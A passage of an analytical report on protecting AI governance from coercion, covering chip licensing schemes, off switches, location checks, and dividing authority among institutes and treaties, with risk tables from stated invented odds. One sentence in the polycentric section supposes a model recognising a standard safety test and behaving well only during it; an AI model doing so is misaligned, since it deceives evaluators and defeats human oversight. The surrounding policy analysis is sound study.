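| Expiring licences | Can cut off chosen owners and approve forbidden work | Chips stop as their licences run out | Forge a licence or defeat the enclosure |
| Fixed ruleset | No keys exist | No effect | Find a flaw that nobody can repair |

A compromise is to start with strict rules that can only become more permissive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls this a ratchet. An outsider who coerced the signers could get a dangerous activity allowed, but could not use the rules to shut down a competitor. The drawback is that governments could not tighten the rules after discovering a new danger.

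### Thirty days of silence

Suppose the state that hosts the Licensing Office cuts off its communications for 30 days. If the office relies on a remote off switch, the system is fail-open, meaning that every chip keeps running when the office can't send a shutdown signal. A developer could then run a dangerous project for a month without the office being able to stop it, and the public would bear the risk.

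Expiring licences make the system fail-closed. How quickly it stops depends on how long the licences last and how early the office renews them. The table's figures apply if renewal dates are spread evenly across the chips.

| Arrangement | Chips stopped by day 30 | Working time lost during the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Remote off switch | None | None |
| 7-day licences, renewed on expiry | All | 88% |
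| 90-day licences, renewed on expiry | 33% | 17% |
| 90-day licences, renewed every 30 days | None | None |

Under the last arrangement, every chip always has at least 60 days left on its licence, but the office would also need at least 60 days to stop a reckless developer by refusing to renew. If a licence lasts L days and the office renews it every R days, a chip can keep working for at least L − R days without contact from the office, and a refusal takes at least as long to have any effect. Designers cannot make chips better able to withstand a loss of contact without also delaying the effect of a refusal, because in both cases the chip simply receives no new licence.

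A fail-closed system puts the owners who follow the rules at risk. A hospital that uses licensed chips to read scans would lose the use of those chips, while a criminal with unlicensed chips would be unaffected. The outsider could demand a ransom from all the licensed owners at once, and the pressure on them to pay would grow each day as more licences expired.

Chips could reduce the harm by falling back on a limited set of permissions instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could run anything, and larger groups could run models the authorities had already approved. In the 30-day scenario, the hospital could keep reading scans while the largest training runs stopped. However, owners would have no reason to install stricter baseline rules later, so a mistake in the original rules could be permanent. An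 approved model might also turn out to be dangerous when nobody could withdraw its approval any more.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another remedy for chips that need regular rule updates. Every approving state must sign a new ruleset, but a smaller number can extend the old one. If there are five states and any three can extend the rules, a single coerced state can block a new ruleset but cannot stop the chips. An outsider would need to control three states to stop them.

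The extension also creates a loophole. After all five states have agreed on stricter rules, three of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in hidden data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for states to block an extension. If there are only three approving states and an extension needs two signatures, any two states can threaten to withhold theirs and make demands of the third.

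### Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a simpler scheme in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a component that lets them run only if they receive weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Buterin wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. He preferred to try legal liability first and saw the chip controls as an option if something stronger proved necessary.

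The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies could not authorise one chip without authorising all the others. An outsider who controlled all three bodies therefore could not cut off one company or sell exemptions to another, which would be the most tempting uses of a licensing system. A published signature would also be hard to keep from a particular country, because it is short enough to send by radio.

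The property deters a state from stopping other countries' chips if the state depends on the same chips itself. According to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. If a one-week stoppage caused 1,000 points of harm, divided in the same proportions, the United States would suffer 750 points and China 150, whichever of them ordered it, so the deterrent is much weaker for China.

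It is weaker still for outsiders who own no such chips, such as a criminal gang. Since all three signatures are necessary, the gang could stop every chip in the world by blocking any one of them, and could then demand an enormous ransom. If each body has the invented 10% annual risk used for the nine founders, an outsider has a 27% chance each year of being able to stop the chips, but only a 0.1% chance of being able to keep them running against the bodies' wishes.

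A state might also have secretly removed the control from its own chips or built others without it. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a state could refuse to sign for everyone else and increase its lead. The all-or-nothing control would then apply to every state except that one, and the scheme would reward whoever evaded it first.

The scheme is also a poor replacement for a licensing office, because it cannot stop one reckless developer without stopping all the careful ones. Buterin's property prevents whoever holds the signing keys from coercing developers selectively, but it also prevents selective enforcement and makes it easier to blackmail everyone at once. Requiring only two of three signatures would work better, reducing the risk of a blockade to 2.8% and raising the risk of a takeover to the same figure.

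### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected built-in controls in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* In it, chief security officer David Reber argued that a hidden way to disable a chip, whatever its purpose, is a vulnerability that hostile actors would eventually find and exploit. Nvidia's chips also run in places such as hospitals, where a sudden stop could endanger people. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the scheme failed.

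He also rejected the comparison with the feature that lets people wipe a stolen phone. The phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it, whereas somebody else would control a switch built into a chip.

The contest model strengthens Nvidia's argument. Attackers would have a very strong incentive to gain control of a switch that can disable most of the world's AI chips, and the defence would have to hold for as long as the chips are in use. Anyone who obtained the switch could harm millions of owners who had no part in the dispute. Even if nobody ever used it, foreign customers might reasonably worry that the US government would.

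Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose controls even if they are safe, because buyers who fear their chips could be shut off from abroad may turn to Chinese suppliers. A few days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. This commercial interest doesn't make Nvidia's security argument wrong.

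The flexHEG papers appeared four months before Nvidia's post, but they answer much of it. Their controls would not be secret, because the designs would be open source and outsiders could compare them with randomly chosen chips. Several parties would have to approve an update, so there would be no single key to steal. If the chips can only verify what they have done and cannot block anything, nobody can use the controls to shut down an owner's chips. Petrie and colleagues note that such chips would give governments no new coercive power.

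Chip owners already have to trust the manufacturer, even if their chips have no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne explain that many chips accept only firmware (their basic built-in software) signed with the manufacturer's key. Anyone who steals that key or can order its use can produce firmware that the chips accept as genuine, although owners can usually decide whether to install it.

These replies are strong for chips that only verify and for voluntary limits, but weaker for expiring licences, which someone other than the owner must keep renewing. Splitting the licence key makes it harder to steal, but the power to stop the chips still exists. Nvidia and the designers largely agree on that point, since Petrie and Aarne themselves list stolen authorisation keys and deliberate sabotage among the threats.

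### Location checks and American law

American lawmakers have focused on a more modest control, locating exported chips. As evidence of smuggling, Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted computer whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret identity key and putting it in a device near the trusted computer, so the enclosure matters even for this simple check.

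Checking a chip's location doesn't require the power to disable it. But if the chip stops working whenever it fails the check, the operator of the trusted computer used for the check can disable it by no longer sending messages. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding each chip's identity during the check and letting chips use trusted computers run by several states.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips. Exporters would have had to report chips that ended up in the wrong place, and the government would have studied whether to require further controls. The bill did not itself require an off switch. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

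Nvidia objects less to features that locate chips than to off switches. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that estimates which country a chip is in from how long its messages take to travel. Customers could choose whether to install it. This fits Reber's distinction between a feature that the owner controls and a backdoor, but a smuggler would not install the software.

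The flexHEG designers had hoped that export rules would create demand for more secure chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that required extensive security at some foreign data centres running controlled American models. In May 2025, a month after the flexHEG papers appeared, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. This removed one of the main commercial reasons the designers had given for manufacturers to start work on such chips.

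### Where the single point of failure moves

Building a rule into chips reduces the need for an office to enforce it, but someone still has to design the chips, make them and approve their updates. Petrie and Aarne note that most AI chips in use in 2025 were Nvidia designs made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A flaw introduced at either company could therefore cause the same failure in data centres around the world.

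A designer could be coerced into adding a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake. Many experts suspect that the US National Security Agency did something similar to an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore recommend that rival states design the controls together and justify every choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only while the two processors agreed. Neither bloc could cheat alone, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Three processors with a majority vote would prevent one bloc from stopping the chip alone, but this would require a third supplier that both blocs trusted.

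Inspectors at the factory could take apart one chip in every thousand and compare it with the published design. If an attacker had altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 altered chips and 1% with ten. Sampling therefore protects well against large-scale evasion of the rules, which takes thousands of chips, but does little to prevent the theft of a model, for which one compromised chip may be enough. Assigning chips to customers at random would help, because the attacker could not be sure of receiving the altered ones.

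The signing keys can be split among several holders, like the nine founders' shares. These holders could likewise have allies in common or be misled by what their screens show. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that a state could not secretly approve two conflicting sets of rules, but they leave the details to further research.

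The update process is the most dangerous of the four because a single update can change every chip and also change who may approve the next update. In Petrie and Aarne's sample procedure, any k of n signers can approve an update, which may replace the list of signers. An outsider who controlled k signers for one day could remove the others and keep control permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for major updates than for small adjustments. A waiting period before any change to the list of signers would also help by giving the other signers time to warn owners not to install the update.

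Petrie and Aarne mention that a malicious update could also introduce subtle errors that spoil a competitor's work without revealing the cause, similar to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. This would be worse than stopping the chips, because owners would notice a shutdown immediately but might spend months looking for the source of the errors in their own code.

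### How close the technology is

The controls that developers could introduce soonest are the easiest to defeat. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that licences enforced by firmware could be ready within a year of research, but rate their resistance to tampering as low. One known attack on firmware is to disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature, which can make the chip accept unauthorised software. They rate flexHEGs as highly resistant to tampering but several years away.

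Sealed enclosures already protect some small devices that store encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the usual American standard, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They still think leading states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they cannot estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters because an attack that takes a month of expert work per chip could be used to steal a model, but would hardly be practical for disabling the controls across a whole data centre.

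AI chips are also much harder to seal than those devices. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across its walls. The chips also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians cannot repair a chip in an enclosure that destroys its contents when opened, so designers may have to put spare chips inside.

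Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. However, they estimate that new chips with flexHEGs built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the replacement would be complete between the start of 2029 and early 2033. Adding the controls to existing chips could take two to four years if it proved straightforward.

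Until then, older chips would remain outside the system, which Gomes lists as an unsolved problem of the transition. These chips matter more in a fail-closed system than in a fail-open one, because a state with a large stock of them could keep using them during a blockade that stopped everyone else, and would therefore have a reason to cause one.

Several parts of the design exist separately. Researchers have built a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, and others have used confidential computing to test a model without revealing the model or the test. But the flexHEG papers report no trial of the whole system, and none in which several governments jointly signed an update or dealt with a government that refused to sign. Governments could rehearse both situations with a few dozen prototype chips, long before deciding whether to put the controls in millions of chips.

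## Dividing powers among several institutions

A split key protects one decision inside one institution. A treaty can also divide authority over AI among several institutions, so that an outsider who seizes one gains only part of that authority. Nobody has yet tested such a division under attack, so the evidence comes from trade and environmental treaties, two detailed proposals, a survey of experts and the recent experience of national institutes. The accounts of how the proposals might fail rest on reasoning, and the odds are calculated from invented numbers.

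### Separation and duplication

*Separation* gives different tasks to different bodies. One might set the rules, another inspect developers, a third punish violations and a fourth develop frontier AI. With *duplication*, several bodies do the same task, as when the British and American institutes both test a model.

Dividing powers among several institutions limits what a coercer gains by capturing one of them, since a captured inspectorate cannot rewrite the rules or fine anyone. But each task still has a single point of failure. A coercer who wants one dangerous model approved may need to capture only the inspectorate, because the enforcer will accept a false report in good faith. The coercer could also stop the enforcer from acting on an accurate report.

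When several bodies do the same job, a coercer has to compromise several of them, and the number depends on how their decisions combine. If there are three inspectorates and two must agree, the coercer has to compromise two, whether to get a false result or to prevent any result.

The table assumes that there are four tasks and that an outsider has a 10% chance each year of compromising any given institution, independently of the others. This is the same invented risk used for the nine founders.

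| Arrangement | Institutions | Chance of losing at least one task | Chance of losing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body does everything | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Four bodies do one task each | 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| Three bodies each do everything, and two must agree | 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three bodies for each task, and two must agree | 12 | 11% | 0.00006% |

Four separate bodies are far less likely than one to lose control of every task, but more than three times as likely to lose control of at least one. If control of a single task is enough to cause a catastrophe, separation alone increases the risk. Using both methods requires twelve institutions, and the chance of losing at least one task is still about the same as with a single body.

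The table overstates the benefit of duplicating development, because developers do not vote on a shared result. A second developer gives thieves another set of model weights to try to steal. Duplication works best for judgements that several bodies can make and compare, such as test results.

### What older treaties suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks at how central bodies and patchworks of overlapping ones have worked in other fields. A central body's main advantage is its power over states and other institutions. The rules of the World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental policy has no comparable umbrella body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which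 protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its members took almost three decades to agree to correct this.

The WTO's Appellate Body, in effect the highest court for trade disputes, needs three members to hear a case, and every WTO government must agree to each appointment. The United States blocked appointments until the court lost its quorum in December 2019. The EU, China and several others then improvised a substitute for disputes among themselves.

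A central body is usually cheaper to run and to take part in. Governments pay for separate meetings, reports and secretariats under hundreds of environmental agreements, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot attend all the meetings. Several AI bodies would also compete for the same scarce machine-learning specialists.

Central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own rule-making in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues fear that an outdated AI body could survive for years and block better ones, or fail so publicly that governments would not try again.

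Capture can be a problem whether powers sit with one body or several. A single body is less expensive to lobby, and the paper cites undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every forum, while small ones cannot. Coercion is probably a stronger reason than lobbying to divide powers, because lobbying more bodies only adds expense, while each additional official an outsider threatens may go to the police.

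Strict rules can keep powerful states out of a treaty. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. If the rules were split into smaller, separate agreements, a reluctant state might accept at least some of them.

A patchwork of institutions also allows *forum shopping*, in which states take an issue to whichever institution suits them. Wealthy countries resisted discussing intellectual property in a UN trade body and moved the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines also changed forums, leaving slow-moving talks and winning a ban through the Ottawa Treaty. But the United States has led most of the successful moves, so forum shopping tends to help states that already have the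 means to coerce others.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that whether to centralise depends on how the central body would be designed. A body with a coherent and manageable set of issues could do better than a patchwork of institutions, but a badly designed one that governments cannot change would be worse. Before any decision to centralise, they advise monitoring whether the existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill gaps.

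Several institutions that can do one another's work fail as badly as a central body only if they all fail at once. If each has a different task, the failure of one may make the rest useless.

### Belfield's four institutions

The plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies mostly on separating powers among institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs and might eventually have to approve them. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check whether countries and developers met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together, and their joint project might in time carry out nearly all of the largest training runs.

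The table infers from this design what an outsider could do after compromising one part.

| Compromised part | What the outsider could do | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One national regulator | Get unsafe training approved in that country | The agency's audits |
| The International AI Agency | Clear an unsafe country, or have a compliant one cut off from new chips | Exporting states could ignore the agency's findings |
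| One chip-producing state | Hold up supplies for everyone | Existing chips, and other producers of the same part, if there are any |
| The joint project | Steal or misuse the leading model | Regulators, and allies who withdraw their support |

The agency would be an especially attractive target because its findings decide who can buy chips. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a false finding could push a country out of frontier AI even if its data centres were left intact. A blockade of the agency would hurt countries it had not yet certified, because the agreement is fail-closed and they could not buy chips until they were certified.

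Belfield deliberately links inspection to chip sales. Access to chips would give governments a strong reason to admit inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not meet IAEA safeguards. But linking inspection to chip sales also lets a failure in one institution spread to another.

A hostile American government would be a common-cause failure for almost the whole plan. It regulates most of the leading developers and could disrupt the supply of chips. The joint project's computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions. He also thinks the international agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. The plan would thus protect well against a bribed inspector in one country, but much less against pressure from Washington.

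The allies would have some influence because they could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment, researchers or electricity, or threaten to start their own project. Belfield doubts that this threat would be fully credible, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. His better reason for including allies is that a president could not easily misuse the project in secret if several governments and companies had to know about each large training run. He still rates an allied project as less secure against theft than a purely national one.

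### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes dividing ownership instead of tasks. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies. Bostrom argues that property law is better established than any new AI institution would be, and that a rival state with shares in the project would have less reason to race against or sabotage it. Governments could also begin with existing companies, without waiting for a treaty.

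A few shareholders can control a widely owned company if their shares carry more votes. In Bostrom's example, different classes of share carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and founders and other key parties might receive the most powerful class. If 1% of all shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes, so an outsider would need to coerce only them. Bostrom means the numbers only as an illustration, and would ideally spread the votes widely as well.

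Bostrom does not choose between a version with one company and a version with several. If there is only one, an outsider who takes it over controls the leading AGI project, although the host government could still stop the company from releasing a model. With several, an attack on one leaves the others working, but a developer that pauses to make its model safer may lose its lead to a less careful one.

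The main risk to foreign investors would be expropriation, in which the host state takes the company or its profits. Bostrom thinks AGI companies could be more vulnerable to this than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. An AGI company might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame it for lost jobs.

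His defences begin with public promises, backed if possible by laws and treaties, that the US government will not nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. If the US government seized the company, other governments could seize the assets on their territory. Influential Americans would also own shares, so they would lose money if their government confiscated those shares.

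Bostrom also suggests an off switch shared among several countries. Each would regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. In one version, stopping the company would require two-thirds of the countries to withhold their messages. With nine countries, that means six, so the data centres would need messages from four to keep running. At the invented 10% risk for each country, an outsider would have a 0.006% chance of controlling the six needed for a shutdown. However, a government that had seized the company could keep it running by persuading or threatening four of the nine.

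Some of these defences create new weaknesses. Each foreign data centre gives another host state something to seize. Politicians who own shares have a reason to oppose not only confiscation but also a justified shutdown.

The defences also protect property better than access. The June 2026 order stopped Anthropic's models worldwide without taking anyone's shares. Bostrom deliberately leaves the host government the power to block unsafe products, and he accepts that it might restrict sales abroad for security reasons. A foreign investor could therefore keep receiving dividends from an AI system that nobody in its country was allowed to use.

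### The case for central authority

Dividing authority can make coercion easier. If a country's inspectorate refuses to approve a model, the developer can threaten to move to another country, and the inspectorate may give way to keep the investment. This threat would not work against a single body with authority everywhere. A small national institute may also be unable to afford the guards, lawyers and backup suppliers that would protect a central body.

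Dividing powers can also make it unclear which institution is responsible for acting. Suppose an inspectorate reports a dangerous flaw in a model and regards its work as finished, while the enforcer waits for the rule-setter to say whether the flaw breaks a rule. All three can follow their procedures and still leave the model in use, and afterwards each can blame the others. The same confusion helps anyone trying to coerce an official, because an official who gives in can hide the decision among those of other agencies.

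The most serious argument for a central body is that rival developers may each neglect safety for fear of falling behind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts placed competition between developers or states among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that such competition would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if governments and companies continued as before.

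The same experts also put the centralisation of power among the top five. When they assumed practical safeguards were in place, their estimate for centralisation stayed above 10%, but their estimate for competition did not. This suggests they considered racing easier to control, which slightly favours dividing authority. But these are opinions rather than measurements, and the experts were judging the concentration of power through AI in general, which could happen through a company as easily as through a treaty body.

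### The polycentric reply

Supporters of *polycentric governance*, in which many decision-making bodies overlap, think these bodies can coordinate without a single authority. Cihon and colleagues describe how several organisations have worked to reduce greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate conference. Different institutions can also try different policies and copy what works. If a central AI body chose a poor safety test, every country might use it for years before anyone had a better one to compare it with.

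Such coordination can take a long time, however. Dozens of trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but only after decades in which countries often switched forums or did nothing. A group of AI institutes may not have that long to learn how to share warnings.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a federal model with separated powers as an answer to the problem of lost responsibility. They blame today's contradictory rules on confused thinking about AI, which different laws treat as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure. In their view, governments should first work out who holds which kinds of power, then set up checks between those actors. They count advanced AI systems as an actor, alongside the public, the state and companies, because such systems already make decisions with large effects.

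Allocating duties clearly would help in the example of the dangerous flaw. The treaty could require the enforcer to act within a week unless the rule-setter objected. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues base their scheme on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies, so it is less informative about an arrangement that includes China. A national court can settle a dispute between two agencies, but a powerful state may ignore an international court.

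Polycentric governance is possible even with a single developer. A treaty could set up one joint AGI project and have several inspectorates oversee it. The project would have no rival to race against, and an outsider would find it hard to corrupt all the inspectors. But the project would still be a single point of failure, because anyone who blockaded it would stop frontier development in every member state.

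Having many inspectors helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that if a superintelligent AI held public authority, checks that normally work independently would weaken together, because they all rely on people's ability to understand what the authority is doing. Inspectorates run by humans could face a milder version of the problem. If a model can recognise a standard safety test and behave well during it, ten institutes using that test will all reach the same wrong conclusion.

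### Cheaper protection

Governments that cannot agree on a full division of powers could at least give the central body a narrow mandate, so that an outsider has less to gain by controlling it. Cihon and colleagues suggest modular expansion, in which members add new functions over time. The members of the hypothetical Licensing Office could require it to pass a security review before it receives each new function. However, a narrow mandate may leave dangerous gaps in the meantime, and members may be tempted to fill them without a review during a crisis.

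An expiry date ends a body's powers on a fixed date unless members renew them, which limits how long a captured or outdated body can last. Cihon and colleagues list expiry dates and regular renegotiation among methods that have often worked. But the deadline also gives anyone who wants concessions a chance to demand them. If all 20 members of a treaty had to agree to renewal, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, renewal would fail 64% of the time. A majority vote would greatly reduce this risk. The treaty could also let the body continue routine work for a few months after a failed vote, so that licensing did not stop overnight.

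The treaty could name a successor to take over if the office cannot work. The WTO's members had no such successor ready when the Appellate Body stopped functioning. The successor would need trained staff, its own signing key and a different host state, and it should practise the handover regularly. An outsider who already controls the successor could disable the office to trigger a handover. To guard against this, the member states should decide when a handover is necessary, and the successor should at first be able only to extend existing licences. It could approve new models after a second vote.

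A backup site is simpler because it moves the office's work without giving authority to anyone new. It would hold copies of the office's data, like those that let many of AWS's Gulf customers resume work. Some of the copies should be several weeks old, because a backup that updates instantly will also copy any records that an intruder has forged. The site also needs staff, because if everyone who knows how to run the office lives in the host state, its government can keep them from leaving.

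Finally, national institutes could accept one another's test results. Developers would avoid repeating the same test in ten countries, and a country whose institute had lost access could use another's findings. How safe this is depends on who chooses the institute. Suppose there are ten, nine with a 2% chance of being under an outsider's control and one with a 30% chance. If an outsider can send a model to any of them and every country accepts the result, the chance of a false approval is 42%. If the network assigns the model to one institute at random, the chance falls to 4.8%. If it picks two at random and both must approve, the chance is about 0.15%.

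The international network of AI safety institutes, which ten countries and the EU agreed to form in 2024, might spread powers among several institutions. The British and American institutes separately promised to run joint tests and exchange staff. Belfield suggested that the members could specialise. One could concentrate on how models work internally, for example, and another on whether they help people make biological weapons. This would save money and probably produce better research. It would also mean that the institutes had separate abilities instead of duplicating each other's, so only one in the network could judge biological risks.

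Events in 2025 and 2026 showed how much individual members depend on one government. Washington changed the American institute's mission in 2025, and Britain temporarily lost early access to new American models the following year. If Britain had agreed to rely on American test results, it could have asked for the findings on Mythos 5.1, but Washington would have decided whether to share them. Drawing institutes by lot would not have helped, because an institute abroad cannot test a model that the developer is not allowed to send there. For mutual recognition to be a real safeguard, the members would first have to promise that each selected institute would receive the model, whatever the institute's nationality.
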